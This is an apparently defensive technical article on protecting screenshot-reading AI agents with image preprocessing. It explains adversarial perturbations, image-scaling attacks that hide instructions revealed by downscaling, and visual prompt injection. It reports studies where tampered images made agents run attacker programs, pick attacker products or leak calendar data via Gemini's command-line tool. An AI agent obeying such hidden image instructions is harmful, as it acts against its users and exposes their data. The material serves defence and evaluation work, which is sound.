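# Image preprocessing as a defence for AI agents that read screenshots and documents

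## How an agent reads an image and how the image can be tampered with

Image preprocessing, as a security measure, means changing every untrusted picture before it reaches an AI model. The change can be resizing, cropping, recompressing, blurring or removing noise. The measure protects AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Such an agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the commands that the agent carries out.

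Many of the images an agent reads, such as sellers' product photos, advertisements and scanned invoices, come from strangers. Researchers have shown that a stranger who controls a single image on the screen can sometimes control what the agent does next. Altering the image before the agent reads it may disrupt the tampering, but it may also blur text the agent needs, such as a price or a button label.

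### From file to click

An agent receives an image as a file, or its own software captures a screenshot. The software decodes the image into a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A developer can first insert preprocessing at this point, while the image is still at native resolution (the pixel size at which it arrived) and any operation on pixels is possible.

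The next step is resizing, because models limit image size. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, a Claude model divides an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token. An image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Models from Claude 4.7 onward accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longest side; older models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels.

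Images usually exceed the token limit before they exceed the side-length limit. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075×1520 pixels. Both sides are within the older models' side-length limit, but the page uses 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so it is shrunk to 924×1307. A 1920×1080 screenshot is shrunk to 1456×819 on those models and keeps its size on the newer ones.

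OpenAI cuts images into patches of 32×32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail, which is in effect a built-in preprocessing setting. For its GPT-6 Astra model, "low" fits the image within 512×512 pixels, while "original" keeps all but very large images at full size. OpenAI recommends "original" for computer use and for reading text.

Resizing is the second point of insertion. If a developer uploads an oversized image, the provider's server normally shrinks it using a method the provider chooses. A developer who shrinks the image beforehand chooses the method and can inspect or further alter the pixels the model will receive. The developer has to shrink any oversized screenshot that an agent returns through Anthropic's computer-use tools, because the server otherwise rejects it with an error. Anthropic's server turns each PDF page into an image at dimensions the developer does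 not control, so anyone who wants to preprocess a page has to render it as an image first.

The model then converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that it processes alongside the words of the user's request. Preprocessing has to happen before this conversion, because no image remains afterwards.

The model outputs text. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how web agents turn that text into a click. Before the model runs, the agent's software lists the buttons, links and pictures on the page and labels each one, often with a number drawn on the screenshot. The model then writes a short recommendation, for instance to click element 21 because it matches the product. The software discards the explanation, keeps the command, looks up which element has that number, and clicks it.

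If an agent uses a screen parser, a separate program that finds the elements in a screenshot, the developer also has to choose whether to preprocess the image before or after parsing. Preprocessing it before parsing changes what both the parser and the model receive, while preprocessing it afterwards changes only the model's copy.

Other agents return a position in the image. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation gives the example of a left-click command with the coordinates 512, 742, which the developer's application then executes. The coordinates refer to the image the model received, so the software must scale them back to the real screen. The page changes, the software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. A ten-step task therefore gives an attacker up to ten chances to tamper with what the agent sees, and preprocessing could damage something the agent needs at any step.

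### Three ways to tamper with the picture

The attacker may be someone who supplies content to a page, such as a seller uploading a product photo, or the owner of the whole website. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious screenshots, covers both. Either can carry out three kinds of attack, and whether preprocessing can help depends on what each attack needs to succeed.

A *perturbation* is a change to pixel values computed to alter a model's output. The attacker takes a copy of a model, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of the answer they want, adjusts the pixels a little, and repeats this many times. The result may look untouched or slightly grainy to a person. The effect depends on exact pixel values, so an operation that disturbs those values can in principle remove it. In *MissClick* (2026), where perturbations made agents click in the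 wrong place, mild JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%. The attacker in that test had not planned for either operation. A *hardened* perturbation, which the attacker has optimised to survive common processing, is more difficult to remove.

An *image-scaling attack* uses a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows different content when software shrinks it. This is possible because shrinking gives some of the original pixels more weight than others. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes such an attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool. Shrinking the image revealed hidden instructions, and the tool sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The researchers had set up the connected service to run without asking the user to confirm.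 The attack depends on the resizing method, and methods and even software libraries differ, so the researchers first had to work out which method each product used.

Preprocessing can prevent this attack completely by ensuring that nothing shrinks the image, since the hidden content appears only after shrinking. It can also create the weakness if a developer adds a resize step to an agent that previously received full-size images. Attacks vary in how much shrinking they need. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a model fails to recover the hidden message from a 512-pixel image but recovers it from a 64-pixel copy, a much larger reduction than a screenshot normally undergoes.

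A *visual prompt injection* is readable text placed in an image to make the agent follow an attacker's instruction. It relies only on the model's ability to read, not on exact pixel values, so preprocessing that keeps a user's invoice legible also keeps the attacker's text legible. Preprocessing therefore cannot, in principle, remove this attack without making the agent useless for reading.

One image can belong to more than one category. For example, an image-scaling attack often hides a written instruction that appears when the image is shrunk. After that, blurring or recompressing the smaller image works no better than it would against any other text.

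### Perturbation budgets and what the attacker knows

Researchers describe the strength of a perturbation by its *budget*, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, written as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full brightness range. Under 64/255, it can become anything from 56 to 184, a shift of up to about 25%. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, so the altered area needs to be stated separately.

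*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls 8/255 the imperceptible tier and 64/255 the perceptible tier. Perceptible changes can still leave an image recognisable. Two annotators sorted the paper's altered product photos into the right categories at least as accurately as clean ones. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) reports that most earlier attacks on VLMs and agents used budgets between 8/255 and 16/255. A defence that removes changes of that size may do little against changes several times larger, so a claim that a filter "stops perturbations" is hard to interpret without the budget.

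The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. A *grey-box attacker* knows the model and the task but not the preprocessing. An *adaptive attacker* also knows the preprocessing and designs the attack to work despite it.

It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the model, because many agents run on models that anyone can download. Seip and Hein note that the licences of Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL allow commercial use, and their attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had computed it on. The preprocessing can be hard to keep secret too, as Trail of Bits identified the resizing methods of commercial products from outside by sending test patterns and examining the distortions.

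### Two studies of tampered images

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows desktop. Their "malicious image patches" filled about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of the desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. Each pixel could change by at most 25/255, about 10% of the brightness range. The patch had to make the model write out, word for word, a short program the attacker had chosen, which the agent would then run. One program filled up the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website.

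A patch computed for one user request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Patches computed against 12 requests and 12 screenshots together also worked on new requests and screenshots. They succeeded in every trial when the model always chose its most likely next word, and in 75% to 90% of trials when it chose with some randomness. With a different screen parser, the success rate without randomness fell to between 40% and 98%, depending on the setting and the program. A single patch also worked on three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, but never on a fourth version that was left out of the computation.

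In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, the agent resized each screenshot before passing it to the model. This did not stop the attack, because the team included an approximation of the resize in their calculations. They suggest random cropping, recompression and blurring as defences, but warn that these could also make the agent less accurate. They did not measure whether these defences block the attack or reduce accuracy.

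Wu, Shah and colleagues gave the attacker control of much less of the screen in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024, ICLR 2025). They worked in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, and wrote 200 tasks in which one user of a site tries to steer another user's agent, for example into adding a particular item to the cart. The attacker could alter only one image, which took up less than 5% of the page's pixels, and could change each pixel value by at most 16/256 of its range, about 6%.

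Attack success depended heavily on how the image reached the model. Some agents used a captioner, a separate model that describes each image in words, and the team had a copy of it that they could use to compute the perturbation. Attacks through the captioner succeeded in 67% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the team had to compute the perturbation on other models and hope that it would also work on GPT-4o, and the success rate fell to 19%. Without captions, the rate was 10%.

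Each test started on the page that held the altered image, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page. In the appendix, perturbations computed at a low resolution of 180 pixels fooled GPT-4V about equally often whatever size the image was when the model received it, which is more worrying for anyone relying on resizing as a defence.

Both studies used models released in 2024, but newer models are also vulnerable. Seip and Hein changed one product photo among five by at most 8/255 and got recent open models to select it 83.7% of the time on average, against 20% without the attack. Han and colleagues counted only the actions that the browser carried out, and found that the VisualWebArena attack had an average success rate of no more than 17.4%, while their own method averaged 91.9% across six models. Both teams had full access to at least some of the models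 they attacked.

Closed models are harder to attack but still vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and three models of the GPT-5.6 family. That test used pairs of single images and no agent tasks. The result is compatible with the Windows patches failing on an unfamiliar model, because it is much harder for a perturbation to make a model output a program word for word.

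### Why agents and screenshots raise the stakes

When a tampered image misleads a chatbot, a person reads a wrong sentence and may well ignore it, but an agent's software acts on the sentence by buying something or deleting a file, often before anyone has looked. One error can also lead to a worse one. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can open a website where the attacker controls the entire page. They add that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide advises treating everything on a page as untrusted and keeping a person involved in high-impact actions.

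Screenshots and documents also respond to preprocessing differently from photographs, which researchers used to develop much of it. A photograph of a dog contains evidence of a dog nearly everywhere, including the fur, ears and outline, and most of that evidence survives a moderate blur. On a web page or an invoice, the decision may depend on the content of a single region, such as one product photo among five or a few strokes of text. Lin and colleagues call this region the decisive element.

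On the scanned A4 page, at 130 dots per inch, a decimal point in ten-point type is roughly two pixels wide before the resize cuts the page's width by 14%. This helps an attacker, who has very little to alter. It also makes defence harder, because any blur or compression strong enough to disturb a perturbation also affects the decimal point. Legibility is a concern even without an attacker, and Anthropic warns developers that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read.

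## How to measure what preprocessing costs and what it gains

Blurring can make a price unreadable on any page the agent visits, but it helps only on pages that someone has tampered with. A developer therefore has to measure the harm on clean inputs and the benefit on attacked ones before comparing the two.

### Clean cost, robust accuracy and attack success

Suppose a developer runs *n* clean inputs through an agent twice, once without the defence and once with it. The agent gets *U* inputs right undefended and *D* right defended. The clean cost, in percentage points, is the difference in clean accuracy:

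clean cost = 100 × (*U* − *D*) / *n*

On *m* attacked inputs, the developer counts two outcomes:

robust accuracy = 100 × (inputs where the agent still does the user's task correctly) / *m*

attack success rate = 100 × (inputs where the agent does what the attacker wanted) / *m*

The gain from a defence is the rise in robust accuracy on the same attacked inputs. Robust accuracy and attack success need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also make errors that don't serve the attacker. For example, an attacker might alter the photo of a wrong product on a shop page with five products. If a blur is so heavy that the agent picks at random, it still picks the attacker's product 20% of the time. A drop in attack success from 60% to 20% would then be misleading, because robust accuracy would also be only 20%.

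Whether a loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. For example, a defence might lower clean accuracy by 3 points and attack success by 45 points. It would break even when attackers tamper with one input in 16 if a hijacked task is no worse than a failed one, or with about one in 1,500 if a hijacked task is 100 times worse.

### Running the same pages twice

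Suppose the agent gets 186 of 200 clean pages right without the defence and 180 with it, so its accuracy falls by 3.0 percentage points. With the defence, 10 pages changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The filter may have helped on those 4 pages, or the model may have given a different answer only because it was run again.

The margin of error can be calculated by scoring each lost page as 1, each gained page as −1 and every other page as 0. The average is 0.03 and the variance is 14/200 − 0.03² = 0.0691. The standard error is √(0.0691/200), or 1.86 points, and the 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The defence could therefore cause no net loss, or a net loss of as many as one page in 15.

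Using one set of 200 pages without the defence and a different set with it would give a less precise estimate. The two variances would add up (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.155), and the interval would widen to about −2.5 to 8.5 percentage points, because one set may contain easier pages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing narrows the interval when the same questions tend to be hard for both systems. An agent with and without a filter should fit that condition well, since the model is the same both times.

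Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 point takes about 2,700 pages at the same rate of disagreement (7% of pages), calculated as 1.96² × 0.0691 / 0.01². A lower rate of disagreement reduces the number of pages needed, even if the net loss is the same. A defence that lost six pages and gained none would also have a net loss of 3.0 points, but about 1,100 pages would be enough.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. With the variance above, a developer needs about 600 pages for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point drop, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

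A quicker check is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies to two ways of scoring the same model. It uses only the inputs on which the two runs differ. With *b* lost and *c* gained, the statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*). Here that is 25/14, or 1.8, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The runs differ on only 14 pages, so a person can look at all of them and see what went wrong.

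These formulas assume that the pages are independent, but screenshots often aren't. Ten questions about one invoice all depend on the same font and layout, so a filter that ruins one answer may ruin all ten. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Two hundred screenshots from ten websites may give a much less precise estimate than 200 independent pages would.

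Randomness in the model adds noise too. Running the undefended agent twice shows how many answers change without any defence. Miller recommends reducing this noise by sampling several answers per question and averaging them. Ten runs of one page still count as only one page in the sample. He advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

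A developer who tries 20 filter settings and keeps the one that reduces the agent's performance least will probably underestimate the reduction, because luck contributed to that setting's score. Choosing the setting on one set of pages and measuring it on another corrects for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two systems on a shared test set.

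Some evaluations keep only the tasks that the undefended agent got right, which overstates the drop in accuracy on clean pages. In the example, this would leave 186 pages, keeping the 10 losses but removing the 4 gains, so the measured drop would rise from 3.0 to 5.4 points. Some of those 10 losses might also have happened in a second undefended run, because the selection keeps pages that the agent got right by luck.

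### The AgenticPure study

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published AgenticPure, a procedure for comparing defences that process images before an agent sees them. Most of their results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and they repeated the main tests on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There are two tasks, and in each the agent makes a single decision per image.

In the first task, the agent answers a question about text in a photograph, such as a sign or a label. The photographs come from TextVQA, a benchmark that gives partial credit when only some human annotators agree with an answer. In the shop task, the agent sees a rendered 960×540-pixel page with five product cards and a search box containing a product name. Each card has a 176×176-pixel photo above a number, a price and a rating, and the agent must give the number of the matching product.

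On TextVQA, the attacker tries to make the answer wrong and may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255. On a shop page, the attacker tries to make the agent choose a wrong product and may change only that product's photo, which covers about 6% of the page, by up to 64/255.

For the grey-box attacker, who doesn't know the defence, the team prepared eight perturbations per shop page. Five are smooth, low-frequency changes, and the other three are hardened against random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Each defence's score on a page is its result against the most damaging of the eight. This is somewhat harsher than reality, since a real grey-box attacker would have to pick one perturbation without knowing which works. The team also tested what happens after a website processes the seller's photo, which they simulated by halving the photo's size, compressing it as a JPEG and enlarging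 it again.

The adaptive attacker optimises a perturbation through the defence for 60 rounds on each test page. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist. When the team ran a longer attack with a fresh restart against one purifier on 20 pages, the purifier's accuracy dropped by another 15 points.

The development set contains 250 TextVQA questions, 200 clean shop pages and 60 attacked ones. The team used it to choose settings, including each defence's readout, which is the rule that turns several randomly processed copies of an image into one decision. They then checked the main findings on 1,000 held-out questions and 300 held-out pages, whose products came from categories absent from the development pages.

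Comparisons between defences use a *matched clean cost*. Most filters remove more of a perturbation at stronger settings but also cause more ordinary errors, so comparing a harsh filter with a gentle one mostly compares their settings. Lin and colleagues first measured the clean cost of a purifier, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. For each simpler method, they then chose the setting with the highest clean cost that did not exceed the purifier's. For a purifier with a clean cost of 3.0 points on shop pages, the chosen settings were JPEG at quality 60, colours cut to 3 bits per channel, and mild random noise.

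Matching defences by their loss of clean accuracy is only as precise as the measurements of that loss. The measured loss was 4.0 points for JPEG at quality 75 and 3.0 at quality 60, although quality 75 alters the image less, so the difference is probably chance. On held-out pages, the purifier and the three defences matched to it ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 1.5. An error of a few points in the matching hardly affects the study's main comparison, where the purifier led by 45 points of robust accuracy, but it could easily reverse a lead of 5. The matching also has to be redone for each model, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B required stronger compression and more noise.

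The held-out attacks have the selection problem described above, because the team attacked only the 273 of 300 pages that the undefended agent had answered correctly. The purifier's robust accuracy on those pages was 83.2%. Over all 300 it would be between 76% and 85%, depending on how the agent did on the other 27. The selection is understandable, because an attack meant only to make an answer wrong has no measurable effect if the answer was already wrong. But when the attacker wants one specific product, success is well defined on every page, so a test can include them all.

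AgenticPure also doesn't test clicks, multi-step tasks or dense documents, and both of its models are small. The performance loss it reports on clean images is therefore a poor guide to how the same filter would affect an agent that reads invoices.

### Where on the page the cost falls

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the agent's decision, the attack and the loss of accuracy on clean images depend on the same small part of the image. When they blanked out the photo of the product the agent was looking for on shop pages, accuracy fell to 21.0%, against 20% for random choice. When they blanked out one of the other photos instead, accuracy stayed at 93.5%. The agent evidently recognised the right photo and hardly relied on ruling out the others.

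They attacked TextVQA photographs by altering only the strokes of the text, by at most 8/255. This produced a wrong answer in 64% of 50 images. When they moved the same stroke shapes to places without text, the attack succeeded in 5% of 21 images. The comparison somewhat favours the text attack, which had extra rounds and a restart. With equal effort, the text attack succeeded in 50% of cases, still far more than the attack on an equal area without text.

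They purified only part of each clean image to find where the accuracy loss came from. Purifying just the product photos lowered accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page (95% interval 0.95 to 1.16). Purifying everything except the photos lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and the interval included zero. The pattern on TextVQA was similar but less certain. Purifying only the regions with text lowered accuracy 1.13 times as much as purifying the whole image (interval 0.89 to 1.60).

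These results suggest that filtering only the background would keep the agent accurate but leave it unprotected, because the attacker targets the same important part of the image that the filter leaves alone. They also mean that a test set has to contain the kind of element the agent's real decisions depend on.

### What to put in a test set

The developer has to measure the agent's answers directly, because how similar a filter's output looks to the original is a poor guide to how well the agent will read it. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) applied 18 kinds of damage to images of text in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, adjusting each to the same levels on an automatic measure of visual difference. On average across six models, pixelation removed 46% of the original accuracy, random noise 12% and reduced contrast 4%.

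**Small text.** *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) found that most models read at least 90% of characters correctly on clean, computer-rendered charts until the letters shrank to about 5 pixels tall. In frames from phone videos, with motion blur and compression, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. Capital letters in ten-point type on the A4 scan described earlier are roughly 11 pixels tall after resizing. They are easy to read when sharp, but blurring makes them more like the text in the phone videos. A test set should therefore include text from about 4 to 20 pixels tall, with accuracy reported by height. The models in this study saw each image only once, so an agent that can zoom in should do better.

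**Coloured text.** Naming colours is a poor test of whether a model can read. When *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested images at a quarter of their size, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more than 12 points on questions about typography but named colours correctly over 97% of the time. Damage to colour can matter more in charts and tables. Cheng and colleagues shifted the red, green and blue channels of an image a few pixels apart, and several models lost over 40% of their original accuracy on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. A developer can render the same invoice with black, red and pale grey numbers to see which ones a filter makes unreadable.

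Amounts, dates and account numbers need exact-match scoring, because scores that give credit for most of the words on a page hide the errors that matter in a payment. A model can guess a blurred word from the words around it, as Tang and Shin note, but the context rarely reveals whether a total ends in 3 or 8. Receipts are a convenient source of these values, and Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, OCR-Robust, includes 75 receipts.

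In OCR-Robust, models kept on average 83% of their original accuracy on documents, receipts and similar images under the most damaging of 15 conditions, but only 68% on charts, diagrams and tables. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash on clean charts, diagrams and tables (78% against 72%), but less accurate in each model's worst condition (about 49% against 62%). A developer who changes the model has to measure again how much accuracy preprocessing loses on clean images.

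For whole documents, *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) reports results on OCRBench v2.1, CC-OCR and OmniDocBench v1.6, which tests how well document pages are converted into structured text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Real5-OmniDocBench, which physically recreates pages and is closer to what an agent receives when users photograph their paperwork.

**Icons.** The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 90.2% for its largest model and 55.0% for its smallest on the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of dense professional software. In the professional-software part of *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), icons caused 57% of the failures but made up only 38% of the examples. An icon has no neighbouring letters to help a model identify it after a blur.

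**Clicks.** The usual measure, as *UI-Zoomer* (2026) defines it, counts a click as correct if it lands inside the target's box. Large, ordinary buttons are now a weak test, because leading models already score 93% to 96% on the older ScreenSpot-v2 (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, *Right Click, Wrong Box*, 2026) and a mild filter may not affect such targets. PointerBench has harder targets, including spreadsheet dividers 1 to 3 pixels wide, single characters and invoice fields. Sacco and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 hit 90.2% of words but 70.4% of characters.

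Two scoring errors can make preprocessing appear to lower accuracy on clean images. The first is counting every click outside the target's box as a miss. Yuan and colleagues show that some of these clicks still work, such as a click on the label next to a checkbox. The second is reading coordinates on the wrong scale. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on PointerBench because it usually answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead of in pixels, and 78.1% after Sacco and colleagues converted its answers. Preprocessing that changes an image's size can cause the same kind of mismatch, so a developer should check the conversion before attributing a lower score to the filter.

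The benchmarks below are a starting point. Each needs to run with the developer's own preprocessing switched off and then on.

| Content | Where to find examples | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Small text | BSTRB (the phone-video frames of Tang and Shin); rendered text of 4 to 20 pixels | Characters or words read correctly, by height |
| Coloured text | Coloured cells in PointerBench-Sheets; the developer's own invoices | Exact answers, by colour |
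| Digits | Receipts in OCR-Robust; the developer's own invoices | Exact match on each number |
| Tables | OmniDocBench v1.6; tables in OCR-Robust | Correct value from the correct cell |
| Icons | ScreenSpot-Pro; PointerBench-Pro | Correct icon for the instruction |
| Clicks | PointerBench; ScreenSpot-Pro | Point inside the target, after converting coordinates |

### From single steps to whole tasks

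A small drop in an agent's success rate per step can cause a large drop in the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a defence lowers the per-step success rate from 100% to 97%, the completion rate falls from 100% to 54% (0.97²⁰). If it lowers the per-step rate from 99% to 96%, the completion rate falls from 82% to 44%.

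Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and because one error makes others more likely. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls it a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed.

An agent's step is much more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs, most of which had a label for every step. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. For the same total number of errors, this clustering means that more runs have no errors and the rest have more errors each.

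Overall success depends heavily on how often agents recover from errors. Under the simple formula, 54% of 20-step runs contain no error and 46% contain at least one. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents that made a mistake in software-engineering runs, where failing tests and error messages alerted them, still solved the task 72% of the time. At that rate, overall success would be 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.72, or 87%. In terminal work, agents recovered only 19% of the time, which would give 63%.

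Neither figure comes from agents that read screenshots. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Lost in Recovery* by putting them into faulty states on Linux and Windows desktops. The agents rarely recovered when they just carried on with the task. A separate procedure that told them to restore an earlier state raised their recovery rate more than tenfold, although a poor attempt at recovery could make matters worse.

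Errors caused by preprocessing may be especially hard to recover from. If a blur hides the difference between two buttons, the same blur will hide it again in the agent's next screenshot. A random filter gives the agent a slightly different image each time, which may help. Step-level tests cannot measure this, so a developer also needs to run complete tasks with and without the defence, on a benchmark such as OSWorld or WindowsAgentArena, the two that Bang and colleagues used. Complete tasks give less precise results. With 300 tasks, if the outcome with the defence differs from the outcome without it on a fifth of them, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate is about plus or minus 5 points.

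### Latency

Preprocessing also takes time, which adds up over a task in the same way:

added time = steps × processed copies per screenshot × seconds per copy

JPEG compression takes a small fraction of a second, but purification can be slow. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one fast purifier took 1.05 seconds per copy of a shop page on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and each decision used four copies. Processing the copies one after another would add 84 seconds to a 20-step task. The purifier's original version took 45.57 seconds per copy, which would add about an hour.

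Some preprocessing saves time. Sacco and colleagues chose 1024×768-pixel screenshots partly because models took markedly longer to reason about larger ones, so shrinking an image may save more time than the resize takes. A developer should therefore time the whole process from screenshot to click. Long delays can also cause errors, since the page may change while the filter is running and the agent may click where a button used to be.

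## Resizing: hidden content, safe methods and lost detail

Resizing is the one kind of preprocessing that nearly every agent already uses, so the practical choice is mostly which method and final size to use. Some methods let an attacker hide a picture that appears only in the resized image. All methods remove detail, and small text degrades first.

### How software shrinks an image

To shrink an image, software works out each new pixel from pixels of the original. It finds the matching place in the original, takes the pixels in a small window around it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1:

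new pixel = *w*₁ × pixel₁ + *w*₂ × pixel₂ + … + *w*ₖ × pixelₖ

Common libraries resize an image first along the rows and then down the columns, separately for red, green and blue. They calculate each new pixel from a window of original pixels. The distance between one window and the next is the scaling ratio β, the old width divided by the new width.

Scaling methods differ in how many original pixels they use to compute each new pixel and how they weight them. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the single closest pixel. Bilinear scaling uses the two closest pixels along each axis and gives more weight to the closer one. Bicubic scaling uses four along each axis and takes the weights from a cubic curve, which gives the outer pixels slightly negative weights and so makes outlines look sharper. Area averaging gives equal weight to every pixel that the new pixel replaces.

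Suppose an image shrinks by a factor of 4 in each direction, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. Nearest-neighbour uses only one of the 16. Bilinear uses the four in the middle. Bicubic uses all 16 but weights them very unequally. With a common version of the cubic curve, each of the four middle pixels has a weight of about 0.32 and each corner pixel 0.004. Area averaging gives every pixel a weight of one sixteenth.

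*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives a general upper limit on the share of original pixels that affect the result. The limit is σ²/β² for a window σ pixels wide and a scaling ratio β that is the same in both directions. With a fixed window, it falls with the square of the ratio. *Anti-aliased* versions of these methods widen the window as the ratio grows, so that no pixel drops out.

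| Method | Window width in pixels | Pixels used when shrinking by 4 | Pixels used when shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 64 |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 4 in 16 | 4 in 64 |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 16 in 16, unequally | 16 in 64, unequally |
| Area averaging | β | all, equally | all, equally |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 2β | all, with overlapping windows | all, with overlapping windows |

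### Why a smaller image can show something new

Turning one pixel black in a block of 16 light grey pixels (brightness 230) leaves only a speck at full size. But if nearest-neighbour scaling uses that pixel, the whole block becomes one black pixel in the small image. Someone who repeats this in the right blocks can draw black letters that appear only in the small image, while the original shows faint dots.

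Area averaging would turn the same block into a pixel with a brightness of 15 × 230 / 16, or about 216, only slightly darker than the original 230. To bring the average down to 50, the attacker would have to blacken about 13 of the 16 pixels, which would make the letters clearly visible at full size.

Engineers call this effect *aliasing*. For example, a striped shirt on television can appear to have false wavy bands because the camera takes too few samples to record the stripes. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker produces aliasing on purpose.

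An attacker who knows the resizing method and the target size can calculate exactly what the AI model will receive, without knowing anything about the model itself. For methods that work along rows and then columns, resizing is a matrix multiplication, *D* = *L* · *A* · *R*, where *A* is the original image, *D* is the small one, and *L* and *R* contain fixed numbers that depend only on the method and the two sizes. Quiring and colleagues attribute their success in preventing these attacks to the same well-defined structure, which is far easier to analyse than a neural network.

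Resizing is a weak filter against ordinary perturbations. If an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightens all 16 pixels of a block by 8, the average also rises by 8. Bicubic scaling can even strengthen a perturbation because some of its weights are negative. In the example above, a change of 8 can grow to 12.5. Averaging does weaken changes that vary randomly from pixel to pixel, but an attacker can avoid those by computing the perturbation at low resolution. The VisualWebArena attack worked on GPT-4V at every image size because it did this.

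### From mislabelled animals to stolen calendars

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack against image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Many classifiers needed an input of exactly 224×224 pixels, so their software shrank images to that size. In one example, people saw a sheep in a 672×224 image, but the classifier received a picture of a white wolf. Nearly all the default scaling methods in the popular machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable.

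Keeping the scaling method secret gave little protection. Only a few scaling methods and input sizes are in common use, so Xiao and colleagues could find the right combination by trial and error. Their images fooled cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, and Baidu's service labelled one sheep a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. A year later, Konrad Rieck, who worked on the study by Quiring and colleagues, said in a press release that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020).

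VLMs made the technique more dangerous, because the hidden picture can be a written instruction. In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated that the attack could steal calendar data through Google's Gemini command-line tool. It also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent service Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. The command-line tool showed the user no preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the resized one the model received, so even a careful user would not have seen the hidden instruction.

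The calendar theft relied on a connector from the automation company Zapier that approves every action automatically by default. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in its own default configuration, because users have to override a safety setting first. Both accounts can be true because the connector's defaults can differ from those of Google's tool. Google's reply covers the theft but doesn't address the mismatch between what the user sees and what the model sees, which doesn't depend on that setting.

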